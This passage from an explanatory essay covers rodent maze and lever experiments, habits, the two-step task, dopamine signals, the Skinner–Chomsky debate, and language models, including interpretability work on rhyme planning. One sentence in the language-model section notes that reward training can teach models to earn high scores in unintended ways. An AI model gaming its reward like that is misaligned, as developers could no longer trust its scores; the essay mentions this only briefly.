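The same group also tested mutant mice born without a hippocampus and without most of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. These mice kept all the abilities that the researchers tested, including learning within hours and doing better on similar mazes, which suggests that the hippocampus doesn't hold the only map. In the 2024 experiments they needed two to three times as long as normal mice to solve the maze, and one could still solve it at once after a break of 34 days. Zheng (2026), in *Cognition with and without cortex*, traces the delay to early exploration. The mutants took about three times as long to find the water, but then learned a short route to it in one go, like normal mice.

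Zheng and colleagues conclude that rapid spatial learning in mice does not strictly require the hippocampus or neocortex. They add that a few hours in the maze leave the rest of the brain little time to reorganise itself for the task. But these mice had grown up without the missing parts, so their brains may already have reorganised during development. Packard and McGaugh avoided this problem by switching off the hippocampus in normal adult rats for a single test. Esteves, Chang and colleagues (2023) report in *Consolidation of cellular memory representations in superficial neocortex* that mice do need an intact hippocampus to learn places in a virtual environment.

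The tasks differ, though, which may explain part of the conflict. A mouse on a treadmill in front of a screen lacks many of the bodily signals that Xu's mice used to find their way. *Hippocampal Independent Complex Spatial Learning in a Large-Scale Maze* (Wijnen, 2026) also reports learning independent of the hippocampus, in rats that gradually got to know a nine-by-five-metre maze of real corridors.

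Recordings suggest that information about place is widespread in the brain. *Spatial Navigation Engages a Distributed Neural Representation*, from University College London, reports on more than 20,000 neurons in mice that ran through a virtual corridor whose two halves looked and sounded the same. In most of the brain regions recorded, many neurons fired more at a position in one half than at the matching position in the other. This preference was strongest in the midbrain and in parts of the cortex that deal with movement and touch. The mutant mice still have a midbrain, so they may have such signals too. It is unclear whether they use them to find the water, since a neuron can carry information that the animal never acts on.

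The mutants' success doesn't show that they solve the maze as normal mice do. An animal that works out a route from the layout could do as well on a familiar route as one that has only learned what usually follows what. Blocking that route and offering a new one, as Tolman did in 1946, would be a better test than another familiar maze. The hippocampus clearly matters to how normal animals explore and choose places. But for now, the claim that it is the only place where a rodent keeps its map is too strong, because mice can learn and remember a complicated maze without it.

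## Choices after a reward loses or gains its worth

Psychologists also studied what animals learn in a task simpler than a maze, pressing a lever for food. If food only strengthens the connection between seeing the lever and pressing it, making the food unappealing away from the lever should not affect how often the animal presses.

### A food that made rats ill

Adams and Dickinson (1981) tested this in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Hungry rats earned one food by pressing a lever and received another whether or not they pressed. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in another. Away from the lever, Adams and Dickinson then made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, so that they came to dislike it. This was the earned food for the experimental group and the other food for the control group. Finally, the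 rats could press the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food.

In both experiments, rats averse to the food they had earned by pressing the lever pressed less than rats averse to the free food. Both groups were familiar with both foods and had been ill, so neither sickness nor a general loss of appetite explains the difference. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

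A model-free learner's value for pressing would have stayed where training left it, like the value of "left" in the corridor example. The rats must have stored a link between pressing and one particular food. A follower of Hull could reply that the lever triggers a faint anticipation of eating, which turns to nausea after the illness and interferes with pressing. This may be true, but the rat would have to anticipate the earned food and not the free one, so this explanation also requires a memory of what pressing produces. Such a memory need not involve planning, since a successor learner has it too.

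### Long training and the search for habits

According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Adams was the first to discover that rats with moderate training press a lever less after the food it delivers loses its worth. Rats with very long training press as before, even though they would refuse the food if someone offered it. Psychologists call this persistent pressing a habit, and they call pressing that depends on the expected food a goal-directed action.

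Model-free learning explains why habitual behavior doesn't adjust to the change, but not why the same rats would have adjusted earlier in training. The usual explanation is that rats use model-based and model-free learning at once and shift from relying on the first to relying on the second. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off* proposes that this shift happens because working out consequences takes time and, once the stored values are reliable, rarely improves the choice enough to justify the delay.

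The amount of practice is a poor guide to when a habit will form. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reviews experiments from his laboratory in which pressing a lever earned rats pellets only while a 30-second tone was on. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less when the pellets had been linked with illness, a sign that pressing had not become a habit. Rats that can press at any time may form a habit after only about 360 rewarded presses.

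The rats in these experiments got a pellet in only about half of the tones. When Bouton and his co-workers arranged for every tone to bring at least one pellet, the rats did form a habit. A comparison group that earned pellets in half of the tones formed none, although the experimenters matched the number of rewarded presses in the two groups. Bouton proposes that animals pay less attention to their actions once the results are predictable. However, when the signal was a lever sliding into the box, rats formed habits even if half of the trials brought nothing, and Bouton says he does not fully understand why.

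This is hard to explain with the simplest version of the law of effect, in which each reward strengthens the response a little more. A behaviourist could say that the unrewarded tones weakened the connection again, which would explain less pressing overall but not why one group's pressing depended on how much the rats valued the pellets.

Other laboratories have found different patterns. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, reports that rats were sensitive to a loss of value in the middle of training, but not early or late. The early insensitivity does not fit the idea that animals begin with goal-directed actions and later form habits. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol for at least 100 sessions still pressed less after free access to it. They had to press about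 three times for each reward, and Bouton notes that habits form more slowly when reward depends on the number of presses than when it depends on the time elapsed. Individual rats in the alcohol study also changed in different directions as training went on.

Attempts to train habits into people have mostly failed. In one early success, Tricomi and colleagues taught people to press keys for M&Ms and Fritos, then had them eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. People who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while people who had trained for three days kept pressing. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, by de Wit and colleagues, later reported five failures to produce habits by practice, including attempts to repeat this experiment. Two other teams, led by Pool and Gera, also found no difference between one and three days of training.

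Pool and Gera noticed that most of their participants had not reduced their pressing after either amount of training, and suggested that the task creates habits within a single day. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected instead that many of these people still wanted the snack. Someone who is full may press for food to eat later, or because there is nothing else to do.

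Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore replaced the snacks with money and changed one of the outcomes from a gain to a loss. Among 107 students, three days of training again had no more effect than one, and most students stopped pressing for the loss. Those who kept pressing were more likely to have misunderstood the new rule. The researchers also reanalysed the Pool and Gera data and found that people whose snack had lost less of its appeal behaved more as if from habit. This supports their suspicion, although they had not planned the analysis in advance.

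Another test for habits changes how an action affects the chance of a reward, rather than the reward's value. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, pressing a key at first raised the chance of a reward and later lowered it. In three experiments, people with three days of training cut back their pressing as much as people with less. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* also found no effect of practice. These results do not show that people lack habits. The second paper suggests that measurable habits may take weeks or months to form, and notes that even in rats the effect of practice does not always replicate.

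### A lever for disgusting salt

A reward can also gain worth. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but they seek it out when their bodies are short of sodium. Most laboratory rats have never been short of sodium, so an experimenter can observe what they do the first time it happens.

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid straight into the mouth. A metal lever came out of one wall with a particular sound before each squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came out before sugar water. A third lever predicted nothing. The liquid arrived whatever the rats did. They soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some stayed pressed against the far wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

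After at least 50 pairings of each lever with its liquid, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats overnight with two drugs that imitate a shortage of sodium. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats went up to it, sniffed it and nibbled it within seconds, though none of them had yet tasted salt in this state. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers hardly changed. Some days later, when their sodium levels were normal again, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever.

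No stored value predicts this behavior. Suppose the salt lever has a value of −5 at the end of training. The temporal-difference rule changes a value only when the learner has a relevant experience, and the rats had no experience of the lever between training and test. Its value is still −5, so they should stay away. Treating "salt lever while short of sodium" as a separate state with its own value doesn't solve the problem. The rats had never been in that state, so its value would be either zero or a copy of −5, and neither would explain why a rat crossed the cage to chew the lever.

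Ordinary planning doesn't predict that the rats would approach the lever either. A model-based learner would know that the lever leads to salt, but it would judge salt by past experience, all of which had been bad. Robinson and Berridge point out that rats in some earlier experiments behaved as such a learner would. Those rats had learned to work for salt, but when they became short of sodium, they did not work harder until they had tasted salt again. So the rats that approached the lever must have combined their memory of the taste with their body's current needs, without relying on how much they had liked salt before.

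A defender of reward-based learning has several ways to repair the theory. Robinson and Berridge use a model that Zhang and colleagues described in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. It adds a factor κ for the current state of the brain and body:

Ṽ(s) = (r + log κ) + γV(s′)

Here r is the learned value of what the cue predicts. In the state in which the animal was trained, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the cue keeps its old value. If r is −2 and nothing else of value follows, that value is −2. If a shortage of sodium then raises κ to 150, log κ becomes about 5 and the cue's value immediately rises to about 3.

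The formula gives the right answer for the salt lever, but κ must not rise for every cue, because a general increase in motivation should also have made the third lever attractive, and the rats kept ignoring it. The rat has to remember that the salt lever means a salty taste for the increase to apply only to that lever. Robinson and Berridge accept this and describe the memory as sensory and separate from any memory of value. The revised theory therefore includes a small world model that predicts a taste from a lever.

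Another fix is to redefine reward. In *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation*, an outcome is rewarding if it brings the body closer to the state it needs. Suppose a rat needs 10 units of sodium and has 4. A sip containing 3 units reduces the gap from 6 to 3, so the reward is 3. If the rat already has 10 units, the same sip creates a gap of 3, and the reward is −3. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* takes a similar approach and also uses salt as an example. Both explain why the taste changes from bad to good without any learning. But they explain why the rat approaches the lever only if the rat can apply this calculation to a taste it expects and has not yet received.

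One can therefore still hold that reward drives behaviour, and add that evolution supplied the rule by which salt becomes rewarding. But the rats must have learned more about the lever than a response or a single number for how good it is.

Salt may be a special case, because animals may have inherited mechanisms for it that they lack for other things. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* describes it as the only food known to switch between punishment and reward depending on the body's needs. Robinson and Berridge also acknowledge that training with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find a metal lever attractive. But evidence for the basic effect extends beyond their 12 rats. In earlier experiments by Fudim and by Rescorla and Freberg, rats tasted salt mixed with a bitter or sour liquid. The first time they were short of sodium, they chose to drink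 that liquid even though it no longer contained salt.

### The two-step task

Making a rat ill changes the value of an outcome once. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task for people in which values change all the time, so every trial is a small revaluation test.

In each of 201 trials, a participant first chose between two Tibetan characters that were meaningless to them. One character led to a screen of one colour 70 per cent of the time and to a screen of another colour 30 per cent of the time. The other character reversed these chances. Daw and colleagues call the frequent result a common transition and the other a rare one. On the coloured screen, the participant chose again between two options, each with its own chance of paying money. These payment chances drifted slowly during the experiment,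 while the chances of reaching each screen stayed fixed.

Trials with a rare transition help distinguish model-free from model-based learning. Let A be the character that usually leads to red and B the one that usually leads to blue. A participant chooses A, lands on blue by chance and wins money there. A model-free learner should choose A again because that choice led to a win. A model-based learner should switch to B because B is more likely to lead back to blue.

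The table shows this for all four kinds of trial. For simplicity, each colour has a single value, all values start at 0.5, a win counts as 1, and the learning rate is 0.5. The model-free learner in the table credits the win or loss directly to the first choice. The model-based learner updates the value of the colour, then computes A as 0.7 × red + 0.3 × blue and B as 0.3 × red + 0.7 × blue.

| After choosing A | Model-free: A, B | Next choice | Model-based: A, B | Next choice |
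|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common (red), win | 0.75, 0.50 | A | 0.675, 0.575 | A |
| Common (red), no win | 0.25, 0.50 | B | 0.325, 0.425 | B |
| Rare (blue), win | 0.75, 0.50 | A | 0.575, 0.675 | B |
| Rare (blue), no win | 0.25, 0.50 | B | 0.425, 0.325 | A |

A win makes the model-free learner more likely to repeat its first choice, whichever transition came before it, but makes the model-based learner less likely to do so if the transition was rare. Real choices are noisier than this, so the researchers compare how often people repeat their first choice after each kind of trial.

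As a group, the 17 participants showed both patterns. They repeated a choice more often after a win, and the effect of winning also depended on the transition. The first effect was positive in 14 people and the second in 10; seven people showed both. Daw and colleagues then fitted a mathematical model in which each person's choices depend on a weighted average of model-free and model-based values. The median weight on the model-based values was 39 per cent. Reinforcement of the first choice alone cannot explain these results, but a successor learner could produce a pattern much like the model-based one, because the transitions never change.

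### Muddled models

*Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, a 2020 paper by Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare of the University of Zurich, disputed the finding of mixed strategies. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* describes how they came to dispute it. They had set out to study habits with a task of this kind, and got results that neither sort of learner could produce. After several analyses, they concluded that the participants had misunderstood the task. They rewrote the instructions as a story with physical causes and effects, and were surprised to find that the evidence of model-free learning disappeared.

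*Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018), an early report, found that people gave more weight to model-based values when a story explained the task. One group of 21 people heard a story about a magic carpet, and another group of 24 heard one about a spaceship. Each story gave a reason for the rare transitions, but the chances of reaching each screen and of winning were the same as in the original task. The median weight on model-based values was 76 per cent for the carpet story and 79 per cent for the spaceship story, compared with 39 per cent in the original experiment and 27 per cent in a later one with 206 people, both of which used abstract instructions.

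Feher da Silva and Hare also showed how a person who plans with a mistaken model can look partly model-free. They simulated purely model-based agents that learned a lot from common transitions (a learning rate of 0.8) and little from rare ones (0.2), as a person might if they thought the rare transitions were flukes. The standard analysis classified these agents as mixtures of model-based and model-free learning.

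The numbers in the table help explain this. For a planner, A is better than B by 0.4 times the difference between red and blue. After a win on a common transition, the simulated agent raises red from 0.5 to 0.9, so A leads by 0.16. After a win on a rare transition, it raises blue only to 0.6, so B leads by 0.04. On average across the two cases, a win makes the agent favour the character it chose last time, and the analysis counts any such tendency as model-free.

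Another of their simulated agents treated one of the two characters as unlucky and halved the value of whatever came after it. The analysis misclassified this agent as a mixture too. Real participants can hold beliefs that no researcher has thought of, so this explanation is hard to exclude by fitting a longer list of models.

Researchers can also mistake model-free learning for planning. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, show that after small changes to the task's design, a purely model-free agent can produce the pattern usually taken as a sign of planning.

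Other researchers continue to report mixtures of model-based and model-free learning. In *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, the average weight on model-based values was 63 per cent. This does little to answer the criticism, since the same analysis would also show a mixture if people were planning with muddled models. Brain activity offers a partly separate check. Ding, in a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, addressed the doubts about model-free learning by scanning many people during the task, and found signs of both kinds of learning. But the expected brain signals still come from the same two mathematical models, so this method could also miss a third kind of learner.

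Better instructions also change what the experiment measures. An experimenter who explains why a spaceship sometimes lands on the wrong planet has given participants most of the world model. People who get no description of the task mostly start with choices that look model-free, and only a minority learn to use the transitions from experience alone. Feher da Silva and Hare's results are therefore good evidence about how people choose once they understand a situation, but weaker evidence about how they reach that understanding.

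Participants also had little reason to plan. Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* show that model-based choices earn no more money than model-free ones in the original task. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) conclude that how much people use a model depends on what the task demands. A single percentage from one task is therefore weak evidence of how much people plan in general.

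Neither position in this dispute supports the reward-only account. Daw and colleagues argue that people combine reinforcement with a model of the task, while Feher da Silva and Hare argue that people use a model nearly all the time, though often a wrong one.

### What dopamine signals

The best biological evidence for reward-based learning comes from recordings of dopamine neurons. Wolfram Schultz and his co-workers recorded them in monkeys that received drops of juice. At first the neurons fired in a burst when the juice arrived unexpectedly. After a light had preceded the juice many times, they fired when the light came on and no longer when the juice arrived. If the expected juice then didn't come, their firing fell below its resting rate at about the time the juice was due.

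The error δ in the temporal-difference rule changes in the same way. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting. Before learning, every value is zero, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After learning, the light has a value of 1. The light is unexpected, so it produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and the expected juice produces 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice does not come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague made this connection in 1997.

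On the standard view, this signal also belongs to a model-free system, which has no representation of the task's structure. Daw and colleagues tested this by scanning participants' brains during the two-step task. They expected activity in the ventral striatum, a region that receives many dopamine fibres, to follow only model-free errors, but it fitted a mixture of model-free and model-based errors. The signal was more model-based in people whose choices were more model-based.

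A scanner measures blood oxygen, not dopamine, so this is indirect evidence about the neurons. The labels also depend on the analysis of choices that Feher da Silva and Hare criticise. Even so, errors computed only from past reward did not fit the activity.

A defender can keep the equation but change its inputs. The equation subtracts an old prediction from a new one, and it works the same way whether the predictions come from stored values or from a model. Recordings that match δ are therefore evidence that the brain learns from errors in its predictions of reward, but not that it makes those predictions without a model.

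Experiments with salt separately test the reward term. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports recordings from dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain, while rats tasted a salty solution. The neurons' activity fell below baseline in rats with normal sodium levels, but in rats short of sodium it rose in large peaks, higher than those for sugar. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* reproduces this kind of change by adding bodily need to an otherwise conventional reward-learning program. The recordings support a reward that depends on the state of the body. But because these rats were already tasting salt, the recordings do not explain how Robinson and Berridge's rats could want the salt before they tasted it.

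Robinson and Berridge looked for traces of that moment in a separate group of rats by measuring Fos, a protein that builds up in neurons after strong activity. In the ventral tegmental area, Fos was more than 450 per cent above normal in rats that were short of sodium and had just met the salt lever. *Limbic control* found that a sodium shortage by itself did not change Fos in the midbrain dopamine regions. Together, these findings suggest that the region responds to the combination of need and cue. But Fos accumulates too slowly to distinguish a brief teaching signal from a longer state of wanting.

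Experiments that change the activity of dopamine neurons are harder to explain with a single account. *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* cites one study in which blocking the path from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, reduced animals' sodium intake, and another in which exciting dopamine neurons reduced it in sodium-depleted mice. If dopamine simply made animals want salt, the two manipulations should have had opposite effects.

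### Habits

Animals also form habits, as some experiments show very clearly. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned which of two levers to press for sugar pellets when a particular signal came on. The experimenters then gave some of the rats an aversion to the pellets, and these rats ate far fewer. When pressing produced no pellets, they still pressed the correct lever as much as the other rats did. When pressing produced pellets again, they pressed less than the others. The aversion affected their pressing only after they encountered the pellets again, just as a model-free learner has to run the corridor before it can correct its value for "left".

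*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (Manusky, Green and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difference between short and long training that Adams found in rats. The 27 mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. In the last stage of training, some practised for two days and others for seven. Before a test without rewards, the mice could drink as much as they wanted of either the flavour they had worked for or the other one. Mice with two days of practice pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for than after drinking the other, while mice with seven days pressed about equally in both cases.

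In a second test, the drink arrived every 20 seconds, but each lever press restarted the clock. The mice with long training pressed more than the others out of habit, so they got less of the drink they had learned to press for.

Manusky and colleagues also used a virus to give neurons in the dorsolateral striatum a receptor that let a drug quieten them. Silencing this region had made Packard and McGaugh's rats go back to the remembered place in the plus maze. When the researchers quietened it in mice that had trained for a long time, the mice again took account of whether they still wanted the drink and of what pressing now did. Sluggishness alone would not explain this, because it would have reduced pressing equally for both flavours.

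The long-trained mice must therefore have kept some knowledge of what the lever produced. Bouton reaches a similar conclusion from experiments without surgery. An unexpected reward or a move to new surroundings can make a habitual action goal-directed again, which suggests that a habit suppresses the older knowledge rather than erasing it.

Habits in people may also be easier to see when something limits deliberate thought. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which people gave well-practised but outdated responses when they had to answer very fast, and correct ones when they had more time. The method is not yet reliable, since *Does time pressure reveal habits?* reports different results from two versions of it.

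The reward-only account survives only as a theory of habits, in the form of Thorndike's law of effect. After rewarded practice, an animal can keep making a response in the right setting whether or not it still wants the result. Bouton accepts this use of the law but says it can no longer serve as a complete theory of how animals learn to act, because it doesn't explain why a rat stops pressing for a food as soon as it no longer wants it.

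## Speech: Skinner, his critics and language models that choose words ahead

A rat in a lever experiment repeats one act hundreds of times, so reward has many chances to strengthen it, but people say most of their longer sentences only once. A theory that explains acts by past rewards therefore has to explain how a speaker puts words in the right order to form a sentence that nobody has rewarded before.

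### Lashley on the order of words

The usual behaviourist explanation was a chain of reflexes, in which each movement produces sensations that trigger the next movement, so saying one word sets off the next. Rosenbaum, Cohen and colleagues attribute this view to Watson, among others, in *The problem of serial order in behavior* (2007). Karl Lashley, a Harvard neurophysiologist who had worked with Watson as a young man, argued against it in 1951.

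Lashley pointed out that people can carry out a sequence of movements even when they get no sensations back from them. Skilled movements can also be too fast to be a chain in which the feel of one movement reaches the brain and starts the next. He estimated that a musician's fingers make up to 16 strokes a second, which leaves about 60 milliseconds for each.

A chain also has trouble with words that can be followed by different words. Lashley made up a sentence in which the same sound occurs six times, as "wright", "rite", "write" and three senses of "right" (a direction, a judgement and an entitlement). A different word follows each time, so a link from the sound alone could not select the correct one. *A Dynamical Model of Hierarchical Selection and Coordination in Speech Planning* notes in its summary of his case that words far apart can also depend on each other. In "the dogs that chased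 the cat are tired", the verb "are" agrees with "dogs", five words earlier, and not with "cat" beside it.

Lashley's best evidence came from slips of the tongue. Someone who means to say "our dear old queen" may say "our queer old dean", where the first sound of "queen" comes out two words early. In a strict chain, nothing activates "queen" until the speaker has said "old", so its first sound could not appear in an earlier word. Lashley concluded that later words are already "primed" while the speaker is still saying earlier ones. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* uses his terms to explain that a later word comes out early when it is more strongly primed than the intended one.

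Slips also follow grammatical rules. Language Log's *Slips of the finger vs. slips of the tongue* quotes the psychologist Gary Dell's observation that nouns mostly replace nouns and verbs replace verbs. Rosenbaum and colleagues give the example of a baseball announcer who says "two out and one runs" when he means "two outs and one run". He pronounces the misplaced "s" like a "z", as "runs" requires, rather than as the hard "s" in "outs", so he must have worked out the sound after the ending had moved.

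Later experiments supported Lashley. People take longer to begin a long sequence of movements than a short one, which suggests they prepare some of it beforehand. *Sequence Complexity Effects on Speech Production* finds compelling evidence in errors and reaction times that most or all items in a coming stretch of speech are active before it begins. *Parallel Models of Serial Behaviour* (1995) describes computer models of this kind, in which several responses are active together and compete. In a common design, the strongest response goes first and is then suppressed so the next can follow.

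A queue like this is a plan only in a limited sense. The speaker has the later words ready but may not have compared alternatives and their consequences, as a rat does when it plans which of two corridors to take. Lashley's argument also doesn't explain how the speaker learned to order words, and reward might have strengthened whole arrangements of words. But the argument does rule out one simple version of the claim that animals learn only tendencies to respond, in which each response is triggered by the one before it.

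### Skinner on speech

Skinner did not think chains of responses could explain speech. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), he accepted that several responses can be strong at the same moment and used this to explain many verbal slips. He thought speech follows the same laws as a rat's bar-pressing, except that its rewards come through other people.

Skinner sorted utterances by what controls them. A "mand" is a request, such as "water", which a thirsty person makes because listeners have brought water in the past. A "tact" names or describes something present, as when a child sees a chair, says "chair" and hears approval. An "intraverbal" response follows other words, as "four" follows "two plus two". He attributed most of grammar to "autoclitics", responses that comment on or arrange the speaker's other responses, such as "I think", "not" and word order.

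The book reported hardly any experiments on speech. Skinner was confident that what he had learned from rats and pigeons would apply to it, and he interpreted everyday examples. Chomsky concentrated on this extension of laboratory findings to conversation.

### Chomsky's review

Chomsky (1959), in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, examined Skinner's technical terms one at a time. In a laboratory, the stimulus is a light or tone that the experimenter can specify in advance. Skinner's examples from outside the laboratory included a painting that prompts a viewer to say "Dutch", a response supposedly controlled by subtle properties of the picture. Chomsky asked what Skinner would say if the viewer had remarked instead that the picture hung too low, that it clashed with the wallpaper, or that last summer's camping trip had been fun. Skinner could always name some property of the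 situation that controlled the remark, but only after hearing it, so he could not use the stimulus to predict what the viewer would say.

The term "response" causes a similar problem. The strength of a rat's tendency to press a bar can be measured by how often it presses. For speech, Skinner suggested that loudness, speed and repetition also indicate strength. Chomsky replied that a quiet "beautiful" after a long silence may impress the owner of a painting just as much as shouting "Beautiful!" many times without a pause, though it would score very low on Skinner's measures.

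Chomsky's objection to "reinforcement" matters most for the reward-only account. In the laboratory, reinforcement is a definite event, such as the delivery of a food pellet after a rat presses a lever. But Skinner also wrote that people talk to themselves because it is reinforcing, and that writers are reinforced by readers they will never meet. Chomsky concluded that "reinforced by" had come to mean little more than "likes", "wants" or "hopes for". The theory is false of most speech if the word keeps its laboratory meaning, but if the word is broadened to cover every case, the theory only restates ordinary talk about wishes in scientific language. Behaviourists who count every new corner of a maze as a reward face the same problem.

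Chomsky also argued that Skinner's account of grammar could not work. Skinner had proposed that speakers learn frames with gaps and fill them with suitable words. Chomsky compared "struggling artists can be a nuisance" with "marking papers can be a nuisance". The two appear to fit the same frame, but if a speaker replaces "can be" with "is" or "are", the first sentence needs "are" and the second needs "is". To choose the verb, the speaker must know how the earlier words are related, which the speaker cannot tell from their order. Chomsky cited Lashley for the wider point that speakers do more than string responses together.

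In a 1967 preface, Chomsky wrote that he had meant his review to criticise behaviourist theories of the mind in general, and had chosen Skinner's book because it was the most careful statement of them. This overstates the review's reach, because a behaviourist theory with internal maps, like Tolman's, could survive most of its criticisms.

### How fast children learn

Chomsky also pointed out that a young child of immigrants may pick up the new language from other children surprisingly fast, while the parents still struggle with its details despite years of practice and every reason to learn. Children also learn words and constructions by listening to television and overhearing adults. Chomsky thought that people must be specially equipped to learn language, since all normal children acquire complicated and broadly similar grammars so fast. He thought researchers should ask what "built-in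 structure" a learner needs to work out a grammar from the available data.

The speed at which children learn language shows that they already have some ability that helps them, but this may only be a good general ability to find patterns. Their speed does not rule out learning from reward either, because conversation gives a child many small rewards, such as a smile, an answer or a biscuit.

A better test of Skinner's account is whether parents reward grammar. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon reported that parents' approval depended on whether a child's statement was true, and hardly at all on its grammar. When one girl said "He a girl" about her mother, the mother answered "That's right". If approval were the main teacher, children should grow up truthful and ungrammatical, as Brown later joked. Other researchers have since found that parents often repeat a faulty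 sentence in corrected form. These corrections may well help, but they give the child the right answer, whereas a reward only indicates how good the child's attempt was.

### MacCorquodale's reply

Kenneth MacCorquodale, who had earlier helped to defend Hull's theory against the latent learning experiments, published the behaviourists' best-known answer to Chomsky in 1970. He conceded that *Verbal Behavior* was a hypothesis that Skinner had not tested on speech, but argued that this was a reason to test it. In his view, the principles behind it had good experimental support in animals, and Chomsky had not shown that speech was exempt from them.

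MacCorquodale also complained, with some justification, that Chomsky had attacked a mixture of behaviourist doctrines. Several of the review's arguments concern Hull's view that rewards work by reducing a need such as hunger. Skinner did not hold that view, so evidence against it does not count against him.

MacCorquodale replied that Skinner never expected one stimulus, such as the painting, to determine what a person says. The painting makes many remarks more likely, and other conditions, including who is listening and what they have just asked, affect which one the person makes. After "Which school is it?", "Dutch" is a likely answer and a remark about the camping trip is not. An experimenter can check such a claim by changing the question or the painting and observing what the speaker says, which removes the circularity in cases where the experiment is run.

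MacCorquodale's defence of Skinner's terms is fair for controlled situations. Therapists who teach speech to children with autism still use Skinner's categories, partly because a child who can ask for water may not be able to name it. The defence is much weaker for free conversation, where what speakers say depends partly on what they believe, remember and think the listener knows. Behaviourists have no way to list these conditions without asking about the speaker's inner states. MacCorquodale showed that Skinner's theory had content, but he did not show that reward could teach a child grammar, and Brown and Hanlon's evidence suggests that it usually does not.

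### Learning by predicting text

Language models now provide a case that neither Skinner nor his critics had. Developers first train a model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. They train it with rewards only afterwards, for instance for answers that people rate highly or that pass a test. At this stage, models can also learn to earn high scores in unintended ways.

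The two kinds of training use different information. Suppose the next word in a text is "tired", and the model gives it a probability *p* of 0.1. In prediction training, the algorithm reduces the loss

L = −log p

which raises the probability of "tired" directly, whatever the model itself would have written. In reward training, the model writes a word of its own, receives a reward *r*, and changes in proportion to *r* times the gradient of the log probability of the word it wrote. If r is 1 for "tired" and 0 for anything else, then nine times out of ten the model writes a different word, gets nothing and does not change.

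Averaged over many attempts, training by reward pushes the model in the same direction as training by prediction, but only *p* times as strongly, where *p* is the probability that the model picks the right token. If *p* is 0.1, the push is a tenth as strong. An untrained model with 150,000 possible tokens, about as many as Qwen-3 has, would pick the right one roughly once in 150,000 attempts. Prediction training gives the model the right answer every time, as a parent does by repeating a child's sentence correctly, while reward training requires the model to find it by chance first. Since both push in the same direction, a defender of reward-based learning can still fairly call a correct prediction a kind of reward.

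The fluency of these models counts against the strongest version of Chomsky's view. Nobody builds a grammar into them, yet they handle agreement between distant words, as in his example of the struggling artists. A general learning method can therefore acquire complicated grammar from examples. This does not show that children learn the same way. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, whereas Alibaba trained its Qwen-3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Chomsky asked what a learner needs to succeed with the data a child gets, and results from models trained on several hundred thousand times as much data do not settle that question.

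Nor do language models vindicate Skinner. They acquire most of their grammar before any listener has approved or disapproved of anything they write.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

A language model's output resembles a chain, because the model produces one token at a time and feeds each token back in as input for the next. But between tokens it carries out a large internal computation, which could include preparation for words still to come.

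In 2025 Jack Lindsey and co-workers at the AI company Anthropic looked for such preparation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company had released the year before. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to improvise and pick a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a word or a sound.

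The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features, and the model wrote that the man's hunger "was a powerful habit". The words leading up to the ending changed too. The comparison with "like" disappeared because "habit" did not need one. The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and in 70 per cent of cases the line ended with the inserted word. These interventions are like changing "food on the left" to "food on the right" in an animal's internal model and watching the animal turn.

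The model does not seem to plan like this every time. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, though their tools may have missed some. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) add that the evidence comes from a few persuasive examples in a single model whose internals are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiments.

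### What should count as planning a word

A language model can represent a later word in advance without planning it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a program that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. An observer could predict the program's later outputs from its internal state, even though the program has nothing to plan.

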